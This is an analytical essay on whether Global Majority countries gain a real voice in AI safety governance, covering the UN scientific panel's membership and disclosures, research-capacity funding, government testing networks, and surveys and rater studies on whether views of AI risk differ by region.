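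This answers the charge that Dieng fails to represent Senegal, because representing Senegal isn't her job. It also makes the list of nationalities much less impressive. The same *FAQ* promises that the panel's design gives "historically underrepresented regions" a voice. That can be true if "voice" means only that people with varied experience are in the room, but not if it means that somebody there answers to researchers in Dakar, since nobody on the panel answers to anyone at home.

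The best defence of representation through governments is that no one else has a mandate. Nobody elected the diaspora's spokespeople or the directors of digital rights groups, and neither can commit a country to anything. Many governments weren't fairly elected either, but other states recognise them, and they can sign and carry out an agreement. Any body that has to produce law will need states to take part.

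A scientific panel doesn't produce law, though, so it has more freedom. The UN's rule already limits members by affiliation as well as nationality, and it could just as easily reserve some places for people who work in developing countries. In June 2026, the EU asked a similar question in *EU Statement* (2026), from its diplomatic service, the EEAS: how does the panel take account of the research agendas of "less-resourced institutions", including those in remote areas? That question is about universities and laboratories, so it can't be answered by counting members' nationalities.

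### Employers and donors

You also can't tell from a member's nationality who pays them. Oweke counts four members with primary positions at big American technology companies. Judging by the official biographies, he seems to mean Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. They are counted as the members from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, respectively.

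The resolution requires every candidate and member to disclose conflicts of interest, but it does not require publication. The panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, contained no declarations of interests by individual members, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The panel's report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture, and asked for itemised declarations and a standing committee that could make members step aside. They noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. One of the critics, Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body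 that recommended creating the panel.

The dispute sharpened on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology the panel assesses. According to the article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. The acknowledgement doesn't show that a donor changed a finding. The UN's standing position, in the *FAQ*, is that requiring members to disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity helps keep the panel's advice impartial. But disclosure to UN officials protects the panel's reputation only as far as people trust those officials, and readers would worry less about the Omidyar grant and the DeepMind salary if they could see how the panel handles them.

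The EU has a stricter model for its own scientific panel on AI. The European Commission required the experts it recruited to be independent of any AI provider, and it publishes their declarations of interest alongside their biographies. It too selects by country, with 80% of the places going to people from countries in the EU and the European Free Trade Association.

The independence rule would probably have excluded Tadesse, one of only three members known to work in Africa, if it had applied to the UN panel. Where foreign companies run some of the best-equipped laboratories, a rule against corporate ties can exclude the people a workplace quota is meant to include. The UN could make up for this by choosing more people from African universities, but it would have to do so deliberately.

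### How to tell whether a seat carries local views

Ressa told the Assembly that "the hardest part was not the differences between nations", and that members from every region had looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusions. One would expect such agreement if the evidence is clear, but also if the members, despite their 37 nationalities, had trained at similar universities and read the same journals.

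A survey could help separate these explanations. Researchers in Senegal, Egypt, Nigeria and the other countries could rank the harms they think most urgent, and the panel members could do the same. If nationality predicts members' views, Dieng's ranking should resemble that of researchers in Senegal more closely than Aleksandra Korolova's does. Korolova, the Latvian member, works at the same American university as Dieng, so the comparison would hold the workplace roughly constant. A single pair would not be enough evidence, but the 21 Global Majority members together might show a pattern. If members who work in their home countries ranked harms much more like their compatriots than members who work abroad did, the UN would have a reason to count workplaces.

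Records of the drafting would be more direct evidence of whether members carry local views. A member who does should have consulted people at home, raised their points and sometimes had them accepted. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and its responses to feedback, which would let outsiders trace a point from, say, a laboratory in Kampala to a paragraph in the report. Citations could serve as a rough substitute. A sign of local influence would be that the sections Global Majority members drafted cite more research from their countries than the other sections do.

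Local researchers probably influenced the first report only where a member happened to ask them. Members chose their working groups by expertise and had less than five months between appointment and publication. In June, Bengio spoke of "potentially setting up a mechanism for consultations" with outside experts and stakeholders, so no regular channel existed while the panel was writing. A Ugandan researcher who disagreed with the draft could have written to Nakatumba Nabende, who works in Uganda, but the panel had no procedure requiring a reply.

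## The case for building research capacity first

People who would build research capacity first argue that a seat in a consultation gives little influence to someone who can't test a model, pay for a study or publish findings that others have to answer. A right of reply, for example, would be more useful to a researcher in Kampala who had test results to support a complaint. In their view, influence over what counts as safe depends on laboratories, computing power, data and salaries, so countries need those first.

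Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued much of this case in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that benchmarks "are not neutral" and that a handful of institutions should not decide which risks get measured. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the gaps he saw among Global Majority researchers: too few of them can do red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), they lack the computing power to run tests, and existing tests don't fit their languages and cultures. Many also have to examine models from the outside, although a thorough evaluation requires deeper access.

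Some of this capacity is inexpensive to build. At the same event, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a pregnant woman in Malawi telling an advice service that her waters have broken. In the local language her words literally mean "I have thrown away water", and a model tested mainly in English could miss the emergency. A Malawian midwife with a laptop would notice the mistake, whereas testing whether a model can help attack a power grid takes security specialists, protected computers and often the developer's cooperation.

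The cost of even cheap tests adds up, though. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane is working on 50 of them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, added that one evaluation before release is not enough, because results can change afterwards. The midwife would therefore have to be paid for repeated rounds of testing.

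### The Oxford proposals

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "Global AI Majority" for the population of countries mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia, and parts of Eastern Europe. The term includes part of Europe because it groups regions that have difficulty accessing and influencing advanced AI.

The paper names four barriers: poor digital and computing infrastructure, the concentration of AI development in a few hands, data that come mostly from the English-speaking world, and an uneven distribution of talent. Each can make the others worse. For example, a graduate with no computers to work on is likely to leave, which leaves one person fewer to collect the missing data. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) also describes obstacles that compound one another, and lists energy first.

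Wider access has a cost that Adan and colleagues take seriously. AI is dual-use, meaning that a system which helps one biologist design a vaccine might help another design a pathogen. States with frontier companies restrict access partly for this reason. The paper proposes three ways past the problem:

- **Interest alignment** looks for arrangements that the frontier states also gain from. ICT4Peace suggests one, arguing that binding rules on extreme risks will not attract broad support "unless access is part of the same bargain". It compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology.
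- **Participatory architecture** concerns the institutions through which countries take part. The stronger regional bodies that the paper recommends would be an example.
- **Safety assurance** means mechanisms that widen access while dealing with the security concerns.

Adan returned to the trade-off a year later with a mostly different team. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) covers the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities alongside technology transfer, capacity-building and the redistribution of economic gains.

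Neither paper says that countries should wait until they have laboratories to take a seat. *Voice and Access in AI* pairs voice with access in its title, so a strict capacity-first policy goes further than the best-known academic work supporting it. The paper's near-term steps are also quite basic. They cover internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and regional bodies, and a country could take all of them without having tested a model.

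### Access for testers

The conflict between giving access and preventing misuse is harder to resolve for testers than for ordinary users. To learn how much a model could help an attacker, a tester may need the most capable version with the fewest safeguards, which is the version a developer has most reason to restrict.

In 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, publicly, but gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions. UN Today objected that a private company had made this choice with no government mandate or international oversight. It also acknowledged that the model might find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which is a good reason not to release it to everyone. But the company's choice also determined who could produce first-hand evidence about the model, so a laboratory in Nairobi could have staff,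 computers and money and still be unable to test it.

Safety assurance might help here, for instance if approved outside researchers could work with a restricted model in a secure facility. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* gives reasons to expect slow progress: governments treat AI as a matter of national security, and companies see little profit in serving the Global Majority. But much of the broad safety agenda does not require access to restricted models. For example, a study of the advice that patients in Malawi receive should test the version they use, which is already public.

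### Kenya and Singapore in the testing network

Comparing two members of the network of government testing institutes provides a rough check on the argument, because they differ greatly in capacity and neither has a leading AI company.

Governments agreed to create the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and launched it in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members, unchanged as of July 2026, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Thigo said in New Delhi that Kenya was the only member from the Global South, which is true if Singapore is not counted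 as part of it.

A country can get a seat in the network without much research capacity. Kenya owes its seat more to diplomacy than to research. Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, credits "deliberate, strategic positioning" that began when President William Ruto appointed Thigo, the first such envoy in Africa, in March 2024. Kenya joined months before it had a national AI strategy.

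For Kenya, taking part in the network's work seems to be harder than joining it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026 and that three members published papers alongside it. Kenya wrote none of them. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritise when resources are limited.

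The list of agreed practices that the network published in February 2026 drew on work the Americans had already begun. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the consensus behind the list "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" (CAISI is NIST's AI centre) and that American participation aims at practices that "reflect American values". NIST has an interest in claiming credit, but the British institute partly confirms its account, naming a NIST document as the most notable of those that the July guidance builds on.

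Kenya and Singapore have the same formal status, but only Singapore, which has a well-staffed institute, is named on a paper. This fits the capacity argument well. However, the comparison covers only two countries, Singapore is much richer, and Kenya may have changed the guidance in meetings that left no public record.

The French paper may be the most useful of the three for a country in Kenya's position, because a small team can follow its advice. It advises evaluators with little time or money to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to run light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

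### A network for the Global South

Many countries are unlikely to have a testing institute soon, as Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. She was launching the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which hopes to fill the gap with evidence from research and civil society organisations. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, both in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists fifteen member organisations, including Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group; Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute; and the AI lab of Cognizant, an American technology company.

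Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for multilingual AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project and the Indian data company Karya
- a taxonomy of gender-related harms, as the basis for a better database of incidents
- work on procurement, so that governments can use evaluations when they buy AI
- evaluation methods suited to the Global South, with ITS Rio, including effects on labour markets
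- tests of whether existing language models meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

The support offered at the launch consisted of promises. Abhishek Singh of the government's India AI Mission pledged "all necessary support", and Digital Watch also records commitments from Microsoft on infrastructure and data sharing. These promises won't fund salaries until someone budgets money for them.

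The largest project the network has announced since then is a planned Global South AI Safety Report, which Thigo had suggested at the launch. It will examine how people in the Global South build, use and maintain AI, and classify the harms that result. Digital Futures Lab aims to publish the first edition before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. If it meets that date, negotiators there will have a second report to consult alongside the International AI Safety Report.

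At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, said that other safety networks were starting at the same time, including in Africa, in China and through the UN. He wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. There are so few trained evaluators that several networks could easily end up sharing the same people.

### Who pays for the laboratories

The regional centres are small. The Global Center on AI Governance has a team of 13, who run an index of responsible AI, university courses and an observatory. The center and the University of Cape Town lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which combines research with academic programmes and practical training. In Kenya, the ILINA Program brings in researchers early in their careers. Raqda Sayidali, an undergraduate at Strathmore University and an ILINA researcher, contributed to *Why Global South Countries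 Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* with people from a Canadian think tank and an Oxford research centre. Southeast Asia has the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia promoted while it chaired ASEAN in 2025.

Much of the money comes from AI4D, a programme in which Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry are partners. *AI Grants for the Global South*, a blog post from Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, puts the programme's commitments at more than 100 million Canadian dollars. The table adds three grants and an alliance, drawn from IDRC's *CIAIRN*, IDRC's *AI and digital governance*, iAfrica, and allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia*.

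| Programme | Main backers | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4D, individual grants in the latest round | Canada, Britain | Up to CAD 1 million each | 36 months from January 2026 |
| Inclusive AI research network for Africa, South America and the Caribbean | Canada | CAD 2.35 million | 24 months |
| AI and digital governance: a view from the Global South | Canada, Britain | CAD 134,000 | 12 months |
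| Digital Pan-Africanism in AI governance, led from Bremen | Volkswagen Stiftung, Germany | €1.87 million | Until March 2030 |
| Alliance for evidence on AI's benefits and harms in Africa and Asia | Community Jameel, J-PAL, Google.org | US$3.7 million | Not given |

Few of these programmes are about safety in the narrow sense, and most of the sums are modest. A full AI4D grant is about CAD 333,000 a year, enough for a small team but not for much computing power.

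Programmes that do provide computing power often have other aims. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, the Kenyan and Italian governments and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced access to computing power for 130 African innovators working on climate, food security and voice AI in local languages, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). That access will help people build products, but it won't necessarily help anyone test them.

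Outside funding may also bring the funder's priorities. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that states with frontier companies may share AI's benefits to advance their own geopolitical interests. The African Hub and the Global Center's two other main projects all depend on the same two governments, both of which belong to the network of testing institutes.

The Hub's work gives some reason to doubt this suspicion, because a major part of it examines AI-related harms to women and girls through what the Global Center calls a "decolonial feminist lens". The British government is therefore helping to pay for research on a kind of harm close to the bias that its own institute says it won't focus on. But AI4D also supports a network in South and Southeast Asia devoted to gender equality, so the subject may match the funder's priorities as well as the researchers'.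 One would need to see the proposals that AI4D turned down to tell whose priorities determined the choice of subject.

Company money raises a more obvious conflict of interest. The Global Center has worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and on a white paper about cloud policy. Google sells cloud services, and those authorities may have to regulate it. This doesn't show that Google influenced the paper, and the Global Center has other backers, including the Canadian and British governments and the Gates Foundation.

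India shows that a large Global Majority country can pay for some of this itself. Its AI mission treats its 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. Malawi can't do the same on its own. Pooling computing power regionally, as ICT4Peace suggests, would be more realistic for smaller countries.

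### Capacity takes years

The objection to building research capacity first is mostly that the early rules will be written before a country's laboratories are ready. The AI4D grants that began in January 2026 run until the end of 2028, and the Bremen project runs until 2030. Meanwhile, the testing network agreed on a list of practices in February 2026, completed its first guidance in July and has already moved on to AI agents.

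How much this matters depends on what the rules specify. The July guidance mainly explains how to define an objective, choose a benchmark, get a model's best performance and keep logs. It lets evaluators choose what they test, so a laboratory that opens in 2029 could apply it to maternity advice in Malawi. Newcomers will probably find it harder to change the shared conventions, since everyone else's results will depend on them.

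Those who favour building research capacity first can reply that early seats don't help much either if the people in them bring no evidence. The planning committee for the 2025 Singapore Consensus built its draft from frameworks that well-resourced organisations had already published. By contrast, the UN panel's report could cite the mistranslation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides" only because somebody had found the error.

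A seat can also help build capacity. Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital and AI, said in New Delhi that developing countries can learn to defend themselves by joining red-team exercises with large technology companies (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). Kenya got its seat first and has gained some capacity since. In July 2026 an AI centre at a Kenyan university became a founding member of a UN-supported network for capacity development, as JKUAT (2026) announced. The seat may have had nothing to do with that, but Kenya didn't have to finish building its research capacity before it joined.

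Someone must also have a reason to act on the evidence. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant said at the New Delhi launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe", so companies leave safety out of their financial planning. At the other New Delhi event, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, similarly said that governments need an agency to enforce standards if they are to be put into practice. Procurement may therefore be the most practical of the Global South network's five projects. A health ministry that refuses to buy a chatbot until it passes a test in Chichewa has defined safety for its own clinics, whether or not it has a say in other forums.

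## Do views of safety differ by region?

Supporters of the expert position tend to assume that competent researchers everywhere would define safety in roughly the same way. If researchers in Lima and London did agree, a text written in London without anyone from Lima would lose little, at least in its choice of risks. Critics of the expert position often assume that Global Majority researchers would define safety differently and put present harms ahead of catastrophe. Both could be wrong, because people might disagree far more within each country than between countries.

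### Measuring a difference between countries

The average answers of two countries will almost always differ a little, so the important comparison is between that gap and the disagreement within each country. The usual measure of disagreement is variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. It splits exactly into a part between countries and a part within them.

In an invented example, four people in each of two countries rate the danger of a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7. The ratings in the lenient country are 1, 3, 3 and 5, which average 3. The ratings in the strict country are 3, 5, 5 and 7, which average 5. The average of all eight ratings is 4.

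In each country, two people are 2 points away from their country's average and two are exactly on it. The squared distances are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the variance within countries is 2. Each country's average is 1 point away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 1. The total is 3, which gives:

between-country share = 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3

A third is much higher than most of the real results below, but the two groups still overlap. If you pair each person in the strict country with everyone in the lenient one, the strict country's rating is higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, equal in four and lower in one.

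Small samples exaggerate the share. Even if nationality had no effect, some countries would have stricter people by chance, and the share for N people in k countries would average (k − 1)/(N − 1). For eight people in two countries, that average is one seventh, so the share of one third in the example is weaker evidence than it looks.

A high share of variation between countries also doesn't prove that there is a Global Majority view. Suppose the lenient country is in Africa and the strict one is in Latin America, and two European countries produce the same two sets of ratings. Country still accounts for a third of the variation. But the Global Majority pair and the European pair both average 4, so whether a country is in the Global Majority or Europe accounts for none of it.

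A region's researchers, public and government can differ a great deal in their views of safety, yet people often cite public opinion or government policy as evidence of what the researchers think.

### Public opinion

Most international polls ask how people feel about AI in general, not what they consider unsafe. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports on a survey of adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that half of Americans were more concerned than excited, a level that only Italy matched. The lowest figures were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, a much poorer country.

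A June 2026 poll shows a clearer divide. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, eight with advanced economies and seven with emerging ones. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

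Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports a similar gap, which remained after its researchers controlled for age and education. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more likely to think existing regulation and safeguards adequate. This complicates the critics' case, because the people on whose behalf they object seem more content than people in the countries that write the rules. But contentment is poor evidence of safety, since a patient who gets wrong advice about tuberculosis in Hausa may have no reason to doubt it.

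Regions seem to differ more in how much people fear AI than in what they fear about it. The common worries in the Public First poll were lost jobs, misuse and loss of human control, and many respondents described AI that "takes control". Zhang and Johnson don't break these fears down by country, so loss of control may still worry people more in the eight rich countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of older research, reports that people worldwide ranked cybersecurity as their top concern in a 2023 survey, followed by manipulation, privacy and jobs. Bias and inaccuracy generally ranked lower. This ranking supports neither defining safety as preventing extinction nor making discrimination its central concern.

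News coverage shows a similar pattern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted articles about AI by the kind of risk they covered. Societal risks were the most common in every region, appearing in 55.6% of the African coverage and 48.6% of the Asian coverage. Risks to legal rights came second on both continents, at 34.6% in Africa and 29.5% in Asia.

A single scale from worried to hopeful can also hide changes, because hope and worry can rise together. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%, with the sharpest increase in India. Indians may therefore not remain among the least worried for long.

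### What AI researchers worry about

Researchers disagree widely about AI's risks, even before they are grouped by country. In the summer of 2024, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had published on AI and asked them to name the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use led with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Bias got 4.5%, alignment and control 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%.

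The last figure, 3.4%, is easy to misread. Karanam, who did most of the coding, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The figure also excludes anyone who takes extinction seriously but worries more about fraud. Still, no answer reached 11%, which suggests that AI experts do not share one view of what matters.

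The team checked whether researchers in Britain differed from the rest on any major issue and found no substantial differences, but did not otherwise analyse worries by country. It also compared answers by gender, sector and several attitudes. Women named bias more often than men (8% against 4%). Of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, against 1% of those who did not.

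The survey data could still support a rough comparison between the 714 respondents who worked in 47 low- and middle-income countries and everyone else. Comparing individual countries would be much harder. About 60% of the 714 worked in China or India, which leaves some 286 people in the other 45 countries, or about six in each. By the formula above, chance alone would give those 45 countries a share of about 15%. The survey was also only in English, so it missed researchers who don't work in that language.

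The best-known regional figures come from an earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024), which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction, compared with 5% for graduates of North American and European universities. Critics of the narrow definition might expect the opposite. Asian graduates also gave a higher chance to an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10% for North American graduates.

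The "Asia" category covers countries from Japan to Pakistan, and a person with a first degree from Beijing may have spent twenty years in California. The regional gap is also about as large as the gap between respondents who had thought a lot about the question (median 9%) and those who had thought little about it (median 5%). The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that AI experts who knew the basic concepts of safety research better tended to be more concerned, and that many had had little exposure to them. A regional difference could therefore come from what people have read.

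In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese research described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A Chinese professor said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants from Germany and Britain were also sceptical, and one contrasted their outlook with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". The paper calls these comparisons speculative because they rest on so few people. If they hold up, the main difference is between Silicon Valley and the other places discussed, including China, Germany and Britain.

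### Five experts out of 272

The newest large study of expert priorities can't settle whether views of safety differ by region, because it included very few people from Africa or Latin America. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's reasons and then revised their answers. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean, while 79% were from Europe or North America. Even if all five had disagreed with everyone else, the study's percentages would have moved by less than two points.

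Each expert named three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been named by about 12.5% of them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, named by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Although the experts came mostly from two continents, they were far from unanimous, and their leading concerns fall under both the narrow and the broad sense of safety.

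The study's panel also overlaps with the rosters of the main statements. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng are among the study's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts, so the study is not fully independent support for those statements.

### When people judge the same output

Two people who tick the same box may understand a word like "misuse" differently. Rater experiments reduce this problem by asking people in different places to judge actual AI outputs or other texts. In DICES, an early example from 2023, 119 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with about 52 raters for each. PRISM, from 2024, included about 1,300 people from many more countries, but each person rated their own chatbot conversations, so no two people judged the same one.

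*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) uses eight safety datasets, the only ones among 1,062 candidates that recorded both where raters came from and their age, gender or ethnicity. It sorts the raters into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by how traditional or secular their values are and by whether people put survival or self-expression first. It then measures how much of the difference in strictness between individual raters can be explained by their zones.

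| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Where the raters were from | Difference between raters explained by zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | UK and US residents, born in more than ten countries | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | More than ten countries | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | about 1,300 | More than ten countries | 1.4% |
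| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 119 | United States, India | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | More than ten countries, but 97% in one zone | 1.7% (not significant) |
| D3 | Offensive text | about 4,300 | More than ten countries | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxic text | about 1,000 | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, UK, US | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity | 66 harmful topics | about 1,400 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Türkiye, US, Vietnam | 3.3% |

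Zone accounts for an average of 5.1% of the differences between raters, about the same as the 5.3% for age, gender and ethnicity together. Without CulturalFrames, the average falls to 3.2%. Raters from each culture in that dataset judged their own set of images, which makes it hard to separate strict raters from worse images. Differences between raters are also only part of the total variation, because items vary and people are inconsistent. If those differences made up a third of the total, a zone effect of 5% would be less than 2% of the total variation.

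By this measure, culture has little influence, and most of the disagreement is between people from the same zone. But the measure only captures whether one zone is stricter than another overall. If raters in one zone were stricter about religion and more relaxed about politics, the two effects could cancel out.

Saakyan and colleagues also divided countries into four groups by their position on the map's two scales and estimated, for each item, how likely a majority of each group was to call it unsafe. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority would probably call it unsafe in exactly one group and probably would not in the others. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive. One was an irritated comment asking how many more decades the Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from a more traditional group called it offensive, but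 none of the eight from a more secular group did.

In DICES, Indian raters would probably have called 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations unsafe when American raters would not. A developer who hired only American raters would have passed these conversations, about a tenth of the dataset, even though a majority of Indian raters objected to them.

The 10% estimate is rough. It falls to about 3% under a stricter threshold, and some groups had only three raters for an item. Small groups will disagree somewhat by chance, so shuffling the raters' countries at random and counting again would help show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Developers also can't avoid the cost of hiring these raters by asking a model to imitate them. On D3, the only dataset in that test with all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labels everything unsafe.

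Two newer benchmarks show how much people from one country can disagree. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers per country checked each test item. They agreed more than 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether an item was harmful, but when they rated its cultural sensitivity from 1 to 5, their agreement was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) treats whether a response is safe and whether it is appropriate in the local culture as separate questions, since a response can be harmless and still rude. On a similar scale, agreement among Korean raters was above 0.9 for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean ones. People who share a nationality may disagree more when the material is in their own language.

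All of this evidence concerns offence, stereotypes and other content where values matter a lot. It is much weaker evidence of whether people in different countries would agree about the danger of a model that evades human control, or about a medical error. A doctor in Kano and a doctor in Toronto should agree on whether it is safe to stop tuberculosis treatment early, even if the doctor in Toronto can't read the answer in Hausa.

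### What African governments write

Government documents are easier to collect than researchers' opinions, and they show that economic development is a strong shared priority. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They coded each document by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and rated how detailed the strategies were.

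All fourteen strategies scored high on development, but their safety scores varied much more. Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety, with Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the African Union just below. South Africa was in the middle, while Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia scored low. This wide range makes "the African position" on AI safety hard to identify, even among governments.

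When the documents do discuss risk, they mostly cover disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call proximate risks. They found little about what they call structural risks, such as the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology and increasingly capable frontier systems.

The boundary between these categories is less firm than the finding suggests. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like dependence and concentrated power, but Iluobe and Selvan cite them as examples of Kenya's attention to proximate risks. They also conclude that structural risks get "seemingly" no attention, a stronger claim than their remark that the African Union's strategy gives such concerns only marginal attention. It seems safer to conclude that the governments say very little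 about loss of control over advanced AI.

Iluobe and Selvan discuss two explanations for why African governments might give AI safety low priority. The first is that governments short of money for health and electricity treat safety as a luxury. They partly accept this, but argue that disinformation and job losses are already happening, so African governments can't sensibly wait until they are richer to address them. They also suspect that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. The documents can't show which explanation is right, because a speech that omits a risk doesn't reveal whether the minister had never heard of it or had decided to ignore it.

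The study also cannot show that Africa differs from other regions, because it has no comparison group. The list of proximate risks closely resembles what O'Donovan and colleagues heard from researchers worldwide, and Iluobe and Selvan themselves say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. To test for a regional difference, someone would have to code European and Asian strategies by the same rules, preferably with a second coder who doesn't know the purpose of the comparison.

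Even within one government, the emphasis on safety can vary between documents. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its speeches scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said "our slumber worries me more than AI". Nigeria's strategy is among the most focused on safety and includes a formal framework for assessing risk, while its public was the most optimistic in the Public First poll. Neither the strategy nor the poll shows what Nigerian computer scientists would test first.

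### Global Majority researchers who put catastrophe first

Some Global Majority researchers have argued for years that their countries should help prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan, all then at Kenya's ILINA Program, criticised the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for this work. They thought it plausible that AI with advanced capabilities and goals of its own could cause a global catastrophe, and asked what countries like India, Singapore and Brazil could do about it.

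Three of their four claims concern how developers build advanced models. They argue that a country's rules matter if it has supercomputers or data centres that could train a dangerous system. India, for example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them on the list of the world's 500 fastest. They argue that rules also matter if developers rely on workers in the country to rate a model's answers during training, or if people there can adapt an openly released model into something more dangerous.

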